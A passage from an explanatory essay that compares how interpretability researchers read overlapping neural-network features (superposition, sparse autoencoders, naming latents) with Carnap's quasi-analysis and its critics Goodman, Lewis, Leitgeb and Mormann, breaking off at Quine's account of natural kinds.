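# Can overlapping neural features be read as discrete categories?

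## The question, and how networks come to have overlapping features

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In much of this work since about 2023, they split the numbers for a given text or image into a sum of a few recurring components, look at which inputs contain a component, and give it a name such as "Arabic text" or "Byzantine Empire". Naming a component this way treats it as a category that an input either belongs to or does not. Rudolf Carnap attempted the same step in philosophy in the 1920s, when he tried to recover the properties of things from little more than a record of which things resemble which. Philosophers have argued since then about when resemblance determines which kinds things belong to.

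One input usually contains several components. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) decomposed the output of gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that represents a whole text as a list of 3,072 numbers. A sentence explaining what an electrical transformer is had non-zero values for at least four components. Judging by the other texts in which each component appears, the strongest (0.299) relates to electrical transformers and their wiring, another (0.165) to transformations in mathematics and data, a third (0.055) to changing things in general, and the weakest (0.036) to the Transformers robot franchise.

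Overlap also occurs in reverse, when one unit responds to many things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, reports that this neuron also responds to cat legs and that nobody has found a property the cats and the cars share.

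Are the categories that researchers identify in overlapping neural responses real, discrete and unique? A category is real if it reflects something in the inputs or the network's computation, not just the method used to find it. It is discrete if more than a chosen cut-off separates its members from everything else. It is unique if another equally good decomposition of the same responses would also produce it.

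### Features as directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. The word can also mean one entry of that vector, which is the value of a single unit. Researchers usually call these units neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent and use, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a wheel. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had trouble defining "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of the current vocabulary. They considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them loosely in mind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the network does with that concept.

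Most work in the field assumes that features are directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation for an input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. In the notation of Peng and colleagues:

f(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

Here x is the input, f(x) is its activation, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in x. Most features have zero strength on most inputs. The paper's example is the seven-word headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which is about tennis, names two players, concerns an event in England and reports a lopsided win.

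Suppose, for a small case, that a layer has two units and stores three features: tennis along a₁ = (1, 0), England along a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and cats along a₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). Let the headline have tennis at strength 2, England at strength 1 and no cats. Then

f(x) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) + 0·(−0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Someone who sees only 2.6 and 0.8 can't determine which features produced them. Tennis at 3.2 plus cats at 1 also gives (2.6, 0.8), so the same activation could come from a report from Wimbledon or an emphatic story about a cat that plays tennis.

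The ambiguity arises when too many features are active for the number of dimensions, as when two are active in a plane. Peng and colleagues rule it out by assuming that no input has more than K active features and that, in any set of 2K feature directions, none is close to a linear combination of the others. Two different sets of feature strengths, each with at most K active features, then never produce the same activation. These conditions can hold in a space with thousands of dimensions when a few dozen features are active. Whether they hold in a given network is hard to test, because nobody has the true list of directions.

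Some evidence for the additive picture is quite direct. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed a vision network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball, and an image of both. The activations for the first two images added up to something close to the activation for the combined one. Across ten examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels. The sample is small, and two separate objects in one scene are probably a favourable case for additivity.

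The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the weak version is very hard to refute, and that evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. They also find that a large share of the papers that mention the hypothesis use it to justify a method without testing it.

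Their survey includes a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. They fitted linear classifiers to the network's activations to see what it had stored about the board. Classifiers for black against white stones were only 62 to 75% accurate, but classifiers trained on the same activations to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. A category can therefore look absent or tangled because the researcher's categories differ from the network's.

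### Three kinds of overlap

Overlap can mean that one unit responds to several kinds of input, as the cat-and-car neuron does, or that several units respond to one input, as in the transformer sentence. It can also mean that two feature directions are not at right angles, as with tennis and England above, so that a measurement along one direction picks up part of the other. These kinds of overlap differ in how much they weaken the case for reading features as categories. Features can still be discrete when several are present in one input. A headline can belong fully to both the tennis reports and the news from England, because classes that share members can still have sharp boundaries.

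A unit is polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. Interference stays low when few features are active at a time, and Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces superposition under those conditions in very small networks trained on invented data with known features.

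A high-dimensional space can hold an enormous number of directions that overlap only slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims within the linear representation hypothesis, that a network embeds features linearly and that a linear map can read them out again. Even when both are required, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a network should have far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

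If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, because the features cannot each have their own neuron. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that there is superposition, although many people take them as proof. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Take two features and two neurons, with cats along (1, 0) and cars along (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, which puts cats along (0.71, 0.71) and cars along (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron has the value 0.71 for both, so the pictures that activate it would be a mix of cats and cars. This mix comes from the choice of axes, since the directions still meet at right angles, there are no more features than dimensions, and rotating back recovers everything.

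How much this matters depends on the layer. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the function singles out the neuron axes, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with them. In a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, no operation singles out an axis. Barez and colleagues note that features there may lie along any direction, so it is unsurprising for one coordinate to mix several features.

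Rotation is only one of the alternatives. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting values can put two features on the same neuron even when the network has neurons to spare, and that training may then leave them there. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and finance may just track the written word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies neurons that fire for every sense of a word, and argues that they encode the word's form and should not count as evidence of superposition. Features that seem unrelated to a person may also belong to a single concept that the network uses but people have no word for.

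Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call superposition "one hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. So a polysemantic neuron is good evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit for finding categories, but fairly weak evidence about what the right units are.

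### The sparse autoencoder

The most common way to look for better units is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rebuilds the first one's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied one to a single-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and researchers have since scaled the method up to very large models.

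Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent, and the components in the transformer sentence were latents. Some papers call latents features, but Shi and colleagues don't, because the method has to establish whether a latent matches one of the network's own features.

The autoencoder takes an activation h and works in three steps. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix U with one row per latent and adds a vector of biases b, which gives every latent a provisional score. A nonlinear function then sets most of the scores to zero. The commonest choices are ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and discards the rest. Last, the decoder multiplies each surviving value by its latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results together with a constant offset c. With ReLU:

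z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity and is weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Designs that use TopK can omit the penalty because k already limits how many latents are active. When the penalty is used, every column of D is usually held at length 1 during training. Barez and colleagues explain that the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values in z and lengthening the columns of D, without becoming any sparser.

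Suppose the autoencoder has already found the right three directions, and its encoder simply measures the earlier headline's activation, (2.6, 0.8), along each of them. The scores are 2.6 for tennis, 2.2 for England and −0.92 for cats. ReLU correctly sets the cats score to zero. But the tennis and England scores are higher than the true strengths of 2 and 1, because the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and each score includes some of the other feature's strength. This is called interference, and it is why most designs let training choose the encoder's weights separately from the dictionary.

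Both accounts of the headline rebuild the activation perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. The penalty is 3λ for tennis at 2 with England at 1, and 4.2λ for tennis at 3.2 with cats at 1. The loss is therefore lower for the England account, which happens to be right, but it would be lower by the same amount if the text really had been about the cat. Preferring economical descriptions is good if networks store features sparsely, but when several descriptions fit equally well, the penalty simply selects the one with the smallest total feature activation.

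Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. The largest that Peng and colleagues trained on the 3,072-number activations had 131,072 latents, with at most 128 active on any one text. A dictionary of 4,096 latents, trained on the same model, had one latent that responded both to mathematical transforms and to a question about Autobots, characters in the Transformers franchise. The larger dictionary had separate latents for the two. So latents can also be polysemantic, and the number of latents is not a measure of how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of such dictionaries, that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

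### From latents to names

A trained autoencoder produces latents with directions and values but does not name them. To name a latent, researchers read the inputs on which its value is highest and look for what they have in common. When there are thousands of latents, they use a language model to do this. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers show the model some texts with high values and some with low ones, and ask for the concept that only the high-value texts share. They then have a model mark new texts for that concept and check how well the marks agree with the latent's values. Names obtained this way include "Protests or actions of dissent", for a latent trained on news headlines, and "A person named Katie or Kathryn", for one trained on speeches in the US Congress.

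The inputs at the top of the range are a biased sample because they leave out the far more numerous inputs to which the latent responds weakly. People are also good at finding something that examples have in common, so a plausible name for a latent is easy to produce and is only a hypothesis. In a 2021 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the top examples for random directions in activation space and found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons. The agreement check helps, but may not be enough. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

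### Five questions for a named latent

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest level requires only that the activation carry some information about the feature. The highest requires that an account of the computation predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. A claim about a smoothly varying quantity such as temperature could meet even the highest level without the quantity ever dividing inputs into classes. Showing that a feature is a category requires separate tests, because the linear representation hypothesis gives each feature a strength, zᵢ(x), whereas membership in a discrete category is yes or no.

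1. Does the latent fire on all and only the members of the category? A latent fires when its value is above zero, or above some threshold. Precision is the share of the inputs on which it fires that are members, and recall is the share of members on which it fires. Reading the top examples gives a fair idea of precision at high values and almost none of recall, for which someone has to draw up a list of members without looking at the latent.

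2. Is there a gap between members and non-members? A researcher can always pick the threshold that gives the best score, as Peng and colleagues do when they match latents to known categories. A good score at the best threshold is compatible with values that run smoothly from low to high. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports something more encouraging: even in polysemantic neurons, the values for different concepts form distinct, roughly bell-shaped clusters with minimal overlap. That comparison covers the concepts in the test data, however, and inputs from outside it could still fill the spaces between the clusters.

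3. Does the latent recur when researchers retrain the dictionary or change its size? Two dictionaries have no common numbering, so the comparison needs a rule for when two latents count as the same. Peng and colleagues accept a match when the cosine of the angle between two directions is at least 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. This sounds lax. In thousands of dimensions, where two random directions almost always meet at close to 90 degrees, it is stricter than it sounds, although it still lets through latents that differ a good deal in what they respond to.

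4. Does changing the latent change behaviour as the category predicts? Researchers can set a unit to zero, or raise it, and watch the output. The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. Gurnee and colleagues, in 2023 experiments that Shi and colleagues review, silenced a neuron that detected French text. The model's prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Both neurons detected French, but the larger model hardly depended on its one.

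5. Is the latent more than a slice of a continuum? Imagine a network that stores air temperature as a position along a curve, and a dictionary in which one latent fires from 15 to 22 degrees and its neighbour from 20 to 27. Each would earn a sensible name, "mild weather" and "warm weather". Each might come back after retraining, and changing it might shift the network's output in the expected way. The boundary between them would still belong to the dictionary. To find this out, researchers have to look at neighbouring latents together, since no single latent shows whether the space beyond its edge is empty or just belongs to the next one.

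## Twelve sounds: Carnap's attempt to recover properties from similarity

In the early 1920s Rudolf Carnap asked how much one can learn about things from their relations alone. A genealogy, for example, gives only kinship, while a list of historical figures might give dates of birth and death, which are facts about each person separately. Carnap liked relational descriptions because they bring in nothing besides the things themselves, but he also found them clumsy. One can't describe anybody in a genealogy without mentioning relatives, who can themselves be identified only through their own relatives.

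Carnap's *Quasi-analysis* (2022), the English translation of a manuscript completed in January 1923, presents a way to turn a relational description into something like a list of properties. The method starts from a list of the pairs of things that are similar. It then assigns each thing one or more "quasi-components", which are classes of similar things that stand in for properties. Carnap called the method quasi-analysis because it does not divide the things themselves into parts.

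Carnap's example uses twelve sounds, some single tones and some chords. Two sounds count as similar if they share at least one tone. Of the 66 possible pairs, 32 are similar.

| Sound | Tones | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| h | d | i, n, r |
| i | d-f-a | h, m, n, o, p, r |
| k | c-e-g | l, o, p, q, s, t |
| l | c-e | k, o, p, q, t |
| m | f-a | i, n, o, p, r |
| n | d-f | h, i, m, p, r |
| o | c-e-a | i, k, l, m, p, q, r, t |
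| p | c-f | i, k, l, m, n, o, q, t |
| q | c | k, l, o, p, t |
| r | d-a | h, i, m, n, o |
| s | g | k, t |
| t | c-g | k, l, o, p, q, s |

The middle column gives the correct answers. Quasi-analysis may use only the letters and the similarities, and we want to see how much of the middle column it can reconstruct.

### Seven overlapping classes

Grouping similar sounds is difficult because similarity here means sharing a tone, which is not a transitive relation. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. Having the same number of tones is transitive, and it divides the twelve sounds into three single tones, six two-note chords and three three-note chords. Sharing a tone doesn't divide them this way. The tone d is similar to d-f-a, and d-f-a is similar to f-a, but d and f-a have no tone in common. Grouping the sounds by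 chains of similarity would put all twelve in one class, since even g and d are linked by the chain g, c-g, c-f, d-f, d. A useful grouping therefore has to let a sound belong to several classes.

Collecting every sound similar to a given one doesn't work either. The class around d-f-a would contain both d and f-a, so it would give a common property to two sounds that are not similar.

Carnap also considered treating the simplest sounds as building blocks. One can find them from the list alone, because if everything similar to x is also similar to y, then x behaves like a part of y. This test correctly identifies c and g as parts of c-g. But f and a never occur alone among the twelve sounds, so the test splits d-f-a into only two parts, d and f-a. Neither is a part of c-f by the same test, so d-f-a and c-f share no part even though they are similar.

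The similarity circle does work. It is a class in which every two members are similar and every sound outside the class is dissimilar to at least one member. We can build one by starting with a similar pair and repeatedly adding a sound that is similar to everything already in the class, until no such sound is left. Starting with d and d-f-a, we can add d-f and then d-a, and no other sound is similar to all four. These four are exactly the sounds that contain d.

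A class that starts with f-a and d-f can also include d-f-a. Both c-f and d-a are similar to all three sounds but not to each other, so only one of them can join. Adding c-f produces the class of sounds that contain f, while adding d-a produces a class with no tone common to all its members.

There are seven similarity circles in all:

| Members | Their tones | Tone common to all |
|---|---|---|
| k, l, o, p, q, t | c-e-g, c-e, c-e-a, c-f, c, c-g | c |
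| h, i, n, r | d, d-f-a, d-f, d-a | d |
| i, m, n, p | d-f-a, f-a, d-f, c-f | f |
| k, s, t | c-e-g, g, c-g | g |
| i, m, o, r | d-f-a, f-a, c-e-a, d-a | a |
| i, m, o, p | d-f-a, f-a, c-e-a, c-f | none |
| i, m, n, r | d-f-a, f-a, d-f, d-a | none |

Five circles match the tones c, d, f, g and a. The two at the bottom are spurious. In the circle of d-f-a, f-a, c-e-a and c-f, any two members share a tone, but no tone is common to all four: c-e-a shares a with f-a, f-a shares f with c-f, and c-f shares c with c-e-a.

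Every sound in that circle contains at least two of the three tones c, f and a, so any two of the sounds must share at least one of those tones. The other spurious circle arises in the same way from d, f and a. Containing at least two of c, f and a is in a sense a property too, but it is not one of the tones that made the sounds similar.

### Four requirements

Carnap set four requirements for a quasi-analysis:

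1. Two similar sounds share at least one quasi-component.
2. Two sounds that are not similar share none.
3. Two sounds that are similar to exactly the same sounds have exactly the same quasi-components.
4. No quasi-component is superfluous, so that removing any one of them would break another requirement.

The requirement about sounds with the same similarities keeps the method from drawing distinctions that the list doesn't support. The requirement that nothing be superfluous is a principle of economy.

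Using all seven circles as quasi-components satisfies everything except economy. A circle is superfluous if every similar pair inside it also occurs together in some other circle. Each of the five tone circles contains at least one pair that occurs nowhere else:

- for c, the pair c-e-g and c-e
- for d, the pair d and d-f-a
- for f, the pair d-f and c-f
- for g, the pair c-e-g and g
- for a, the pair c-e-a and d-a

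The spurious circles have no such pair. One of them contains d-f-a, f-a, c-e-a and c-f, which form six pairs. Three of these pairs also occur in the f circle, two others in the a circle, and the last, c-e-a with c-f, in the c circle. The other spurious circle's pairs all occur in the circles for d, f and a. Both spurious circles can therefore be removed, which leaves the five tone circles.

The method now assigns d-f-a to the circles for d, f and a, although neither f nor a ever occurs alone. It gets nine of the twelve sounds exactly right without any information about what they contain. It can't be used to identify a particular circle as "the c circle", because the input didn't include the names of tones. The three sounds it gets wrong are the ones that contain e.

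### The missing tone

Quasi-analysis assigns c-e-g to the circles for c and g, c-e to the circle for c, and c-e-a to the circles for c and a. No circle corresponds to e, although all three sounds contain it. The class of these three sounds isn't a similarity circle because a circle must include every sound that is similar to all its members, and the single tone c is similar to all three.

This happens because e occurs only in chords that also contain c. Carnap called such a component a companion of the other, and he pointed out that his requirements rule out any quasi-component for it. A less strict method would not find e either, because removing e does not change which sounds are similar. If we delete e from the three chords, c-e-g becomes c-g, c-e becomes c, and c-e-a becomes c-a. Any two sounds that shared e still share c, so the list of 32 similar pairs stays the same.

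A method that uses only the list must give the same answer whether or not e is present. If it reports e for Carnap's twelve sounds, it also reports e for twelve sounds that have no such tone. Six of the sounds contain c, and one could add an extra tone to any selection of those six without changing the list. The list therefore fits 64 possible distributions of the extra tone, counting the one where no sound has it, and the actual distribution of e is only one of them.

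The difficulty comes from this particular collection of sounds. If a thirteenth sound consisted of e alone, it would be similar to c-e-g, c-e and c-e-a but not to c. Those four sounds would form a new circle, which the method would keep under the economy requirement, and so it would recover e. One more observation can therefore allow the method to recover a companion property, if the property appears in it without its companion.

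### More than one answer

For the twelve sounds, Carnap could prove that the five circles are the only solution made of similarity circles. Each of the five contains a similar pair that no other circle contains, so any solution must include all five. Together they cover every similar pair, so any further circle is superfluous. But he added that in general there are many possible quasi-analyses of the same list.

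A small example is the set of six two-note chords from the tones c, d, f and a: c-d, c-f, c-a, d-f, d-a and f-a. Each chord is similar to all the others except the one made of the two remaining tones, so c-d is similar to everything but f-a. The chords form eight similarity circles of three members each. Four circles contain the chords that share a given tone, such as c-d, c-f and c-a, and the other four contain the chords that lack a given tone, such as d-f, d-a and f-a, which have no c.

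The four circles for having a tone satisfy all four requirements, and so do the four circles for lacking one. Any two similar chords share exactly one tone, and there is exactly one tone that both lack, so each solution accounts for every similar pair exactly once. The list gives no reason to prefer either solution. Carnap advised choosing the one with the fewest classes, but both use four. In a tie, he thought the choice made no difference unless there were reasons for it from outside the method.

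The four requirements allow classes smaller than similarity circles, so even the twelve sounds have other solutions. For example, one can replace the d circle with two classes, one containing d and d-f-a, the other containing d, d-f and d-a. This separates d-f-a from d-f and d-a, but it still occurs with d-f in the f circle and with d-a in the a circle. The resulting six classes satisfy all four requirements, although they divide the sounds with d in a way that no musician would. Carnap's preference for fewer classes excludes this solution.

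### Goodman's two difficulties

Carnap used the method much more ambitiously in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau*. He replaced the sounds with elementary experiences, each consisting of everything a person sees, hears and feels at one moment. Two experiences are similar if some part of one resembles some part of the other, such as a crimson spot in one and a scarlet spot at nearly the same place in the other. Carnap hoped to use a person's memory of such similarities to define colours, places in the visual field and the separate senses, and eventually all the concepts of science.

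In 1951 Nelson Goodman argued in *The Structure of Appearance* that quasi-analysis could not support Carnap's attempt to recover properties from similarity. According to Leitgeb's *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?* (2008), Goodman's objections to the method itself come down to two difficulties, which Goodman named companionship and imperfect community.

The method missed e because of companionship. A property that occurs only together with another adds no similarities of its own. Carnap had described this in 1923, but he treated it as a known exception to an otherwise close match. Goodman saw it as a reason to doubt that the method recovers properties at all.

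Imperfect community produced the two spurious circles. Things can be similar pair by pair, each pair for a different reason, with no one property common to all of them. Economy happened to remove both circles, but Del Sordo and Mormann (2022), in *The significance of Quasizerlegung for Carnap's Aufbau and scientific philosophy in general*, point out that the *Aufbau* mentions only two of the four requirements, the ones about which sounds must and must not share a quasi-component. That version lacks the step that removed the circles.

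Economy doesn't always help. If the only chords are c-d, d-f and c-f, every two share a tone, so all three belong to a single similarity circle and quasi-analysis gives them one property in common. But the chords contain three tones, and none is common to all of them. Economy can't remove this spurious circle because there is no other. The three genuine classes, each made up of the two chords that share a tone, never appear as circles because the third chord is always similar to both members and has to be included. This happens even though no tone here is a companion of another in Carnap's sense. The list of similar pairs would be the same for three soundings of a single tone.

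Carnap's manuscript includes this arrangement, in which each pair of three things shares one of three components, as an example of an assignment that violates only the requirement about things with the same similarities. So the false analysis of these chords satisfies all of his rules, while the true analysis violates that requirement.

Goodman and Henry Leonard had already tackled imperfect community in a paper they presented in 1936 and published in 1940 (Lam, 2018, *Why "is at"?*). As Lam summarises the later argument, companionship and imperfect community can leave the *Aufbau* with an incomplete or distorted picture of experience, and the *Aufbau* has no way to detect this. Goodman still tried to construct the world from experience, but he chose different basic elements for his own system.

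### Lewis's repair

David Lewis thought that philosophers had dismissed the *Aufbau* too quickly. In *Policing the Aufbau* (1969), he wrote, "A mere chance of discrepancies is too bad, but not fatal." By Carnap's own standards, only frequent errors in a person's actual experience would spoil the construction, and nobody had counted them. Lewis found this understandable because the necessary computing power had only just become available.

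He also proposed a way to reduce the errors that come from imperfect community. His example of the problem has four experiences. The first and second share a greenish spot, the second and third a brownish one, the third and fourth a smell of skunk, and the fourth and first a cello tone. The first and third share fright, and the second and fourth a flute tone. All six pairs are similar, so the four experiences belong in one similarity circle, although no single property is common to all four.

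Lewis's idea was to continue the construction and then look for unusual classes. In a further step, the *Aufbau* uses overlapping circles to define "quality classes". Each is supposed to contain the experiences in which one quality occurs, such as a certain shade of crimson at a certain place. Two quality classes are similar if every experience in one is similar to every experience in the other. The class for a genuine quality should be similar to many others, because there are slightly different shades and places, while a class that exists only by coincidence should be similar to few or none.

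This gives a test that needs no outside information. We count how many classes each quality class is similar to, and call those with the lowest counts hermits. Lewis suggested removing perhaps the lowest tenth or, more cautiously, only those similar to nothing but themselves.

Accidental similarities between classes would make the count less clear, so he recommended removing those first. To test a similarity between two quality classes, one deletes it and counts the steps needed to get from one class to the other through the remaining similarities. Two neighbouring shades of red should still be connected by a short route through a third shade, while a colour and a smell that are similar only by accident should be connected by a long route, or possibly by none. Lewis called a similarity a "shortcut" if the route left after deleting it is long. One can remove the shortcuts and then the hermits,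 or remove the similarity circles that gave rise to them and repeat the construction.

The argument is plausible for sight, where colours and places vary by small steps in several dimensions, but it is only about what is likely, and Lewis offered no data. The method also depends heavily on qualities having neighbours, and in Carnap's musical example they have none. Two different similarity circles there can never be similar in Lewis's sense, because they would merge into one larger circle. All five tone classes would therefore be hermits, so the method would remove them all. It also doesn't solve the problem of companionship, because deleting classes can't bring back a tone that never had a class.

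### What pairwise similarity leaves out

Lewis had asked how often the errors would occur. Carnap knew about the problems and regarded them as exceptional, but Leitgeb found that under Carnap's original construction, a person's experiences would be extremely likely to lead to classes that differ significantly from the intended ones. Having more varied experiences doesn't remove the problem. This is a strong point against the *Aufbau* as Carnap wrote it, but not necessarily against Lewis's repaired construction, which is a different procedure whose errors would have to be counted separately.

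Leitgeb divides success in recovering properties into two parts, faithfulness and fullness. Roughly speaking, a recovery is faithful if every class it produces corresponds to a real property, and full if it misses none. It is adequate if it is both. For the step that lists all the similarity circles, the conditions are easy to state:

- The circles are faithful if, whenever a group of things are all similar to one another, some one property is common to the whole group.
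- They are full if, for every property, nothing that lacks the property is similar to everything that has it.

The twelve sounds fail both faithfulness and fullness. Any two sounds in a spurious circle are similar, but no single tone is common to all of its members. The sound c lacks the tone e but is similar to every sound that has it. Removing the superfluous circles restores faithfulness in this example but not fullness.

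Some subject matters meet the first condition automatically. If several events each last for an unbroken stretch of time, and every two of them overlap, then at some moment all of them are going on. Bertrand Russell's construction of instants from overlapping events relies on this. But three discs on a table can each overlap the other two and still leave a gap in the middle, with no point common to all three. Whether similarities form imperfect communities therefore depends partly on the shape of the space in which the properties lie.

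Leitgeb proved that no method can recover properties from similarity in every case, given two assumptions. The first is that the things that have the properties are the same things that stand in the similarity relation. The second is that the relation holds among a fixed, finite number of things at a time, which is two in Carnap's case.

No method can reliably recover properties from a list of which things are similar, because there are far more possible collections of properties than possible lists. Twelve things form 66 pairs, each of which is either similar or not, so there are 2⁶⁶ possible lists. Twelve things also form 4,095 classes with at least one member, and any of these might be the class of things that have some property, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ possible collections of properties. Since a method gives one answer for each list, it can be right about only a tiny fraction of these collections.

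Relations among three things can carry more information, and Rolf Eberle proposed one in 1975: x is similar to y in a respect in which z is similar to neither. With twelve things there are 1,728 ways to fill the three places, so there are at most 2¹⁷²⁸ different relations, still far too few. Adding more places only postpones the problem, because the number of classes doubles with every additional thing and eventually exceeds the number of ways to fill any fixed number of places.

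This is a result about all possible cases, so it doesn't stop a method from working well on some restricted range of them. It also leaves ways out for anyone willing to drop an assumption. Leitgeb describes several:

- Lewis suggested in 1983 that similarity could be a relation among any number of things at once, which also contrasts them with other things. One could then say directly that c-e-g, c-e and c-e-a resemble one another in a way that c does not.
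- Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra showed in 2002 that properties become recoverable if similarity comes in numerical degrees and also holds between items outside the original collection.
- Leitgeb himself starts from different elements. In place of whole experiences he uses individual instances of qualities, such as the red in one part of a person's visual field over a few moments, together with their overlap and their order in time.

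All three put more information into the starting point. This is a drawback for Carnap's project, which was interesting because it started from so little, but the theorem shows that some such addition is unavoidable.

### Mormann's defence

Thomas Mormann has defended quasi-analysis since the 1990s, partly by arguing that its critics attacked a weakened version. The manuscript with all four requirements remained unpublished, and according to Del Sordo and Mormann, it drew little attention until Joëlle Proust discussed it in a 1986 book. She argued that Goodman had misunderstood what the young Carnap was trying to do.

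According to Mormann, in *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis*, restoring the missing requirements rules out many of the supposedly devastating counterexamples to the uniqueness of quasi-analysis, though some survive. The ones that fail violate the requirement that things with the same similarities have the same quasi-components. For example, the three chords c-d, d-f and c-f are each similar to the same things, so they must have the same quasi-components. This leaves only the solution in which they share a single common property, which Goodman would call the wrong one.

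Mormann also strengthens the requirement. If everything similar to x is also similar to y, then y must have all of x's quasi-components. Carnap used the same comparison to find that c and g behave like parts of c-g. The stronger requirement rules out the odd division of the d circle into two classes. Everything similar to d is also similar to d-f-a, so d-f-a would have to belong to both classes, but it belongs to only one. The six two-note chords keep both of their solutions, because none of them is similar to everything that another is similar to.

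Every finite collection has at least one solution. To find one, we can start with all the similarity circles and try deleting each in turn, restoring any whose removal breaks a requirement. The remaining circles satisfy all four requirements, but which ones remain can depend on the order of deletion. With the six two-note chords, if we try deleting the circles for lacking a tone first, the circles for having a tone remain. The reverse order leaves the circles for lacking a tone.

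Goodman regarded this lack of uniqueness as a fatal flaw. Mormann does not, because he treats quasi-analysis as a way to represent a structure of similarities. *A Representational Reconstruction of Carnap's Quasianalysis* (Mormann 1994) compares it to the theory of measurement, which studies how numbers can represent relations such as "longer than". A table's length is a different number in metres than in feet, but that doesn't make length unreal. Similarly, two sets of quasi-components may both represent the same similarities correctly.

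The comparison is helpful but limited. Metres convert to feet by a fixed factor, and both units rank the same tables in the same order of length. Two quasi-analyses, however, can sort the same things into different classes, and there may be no simple rule for translating one into the other. This matters to someone who wants to know which classes are real, in a way that the choice of unit does not matter to someone measuring a table. Toader (2004), in *A diagrammatic reconstruction of Carnap's quasianalysis*, rejects both Goodman's and Mormann's interpretations and proposes a version that uses diagrams to construct qualities in continuous domains.

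Much of the disagreement is about what the method is supposed to achieve. Leitgeb proved that no method always recovers the properties that produced the similarities. This is compatible with Mormann's result that some set of classes always accounts for the similarities. The five circles for Carnap's twelve sounds reproduce all 32 similar pairs and no others, so they are a correct representation by Mormann's standard. They are incomplete by Goodman's standard because they leave out the note e, which three of the chords contain.

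## Red, round and wooden things: when a class of similar objects is a natural kind

A set of classes can reproduce a list of similarities perfectly and still be useless for prediction, which was what the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine mostly cared about. If a few samples of copper conduct electricity, that is good evidence that other copper does too, but a few white things that taste sweet are no evidence that other white things do. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine asked what makes copper different in this respect.

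Copper is usually considered a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests and actions. Quine wanted a more precise definition. He noticed that "kind" and "similarity" seem to be almost the same notion, since things of one kind are similar, and he tried to define each in terms of the other.

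### Two definitions that fail

Given a list of kinds, we could say that a is more similar to b than to c if a shares more kinds with b than with c. This works if the list is finite, but it assumes we already have the kinds we hoped to find.

To define a kind in terms of similarity, Quine began with a paradigm, a central example of the kind, and a foil, something that just fails to belong. The kind then contains everything that is more similar to the paradigm than the foil is. This definition works well for cards that differ only in colour. If the paradigm is a card in a central shade of red and the foil is a card slightly too orange to count as red, the definition picks out the red cards.

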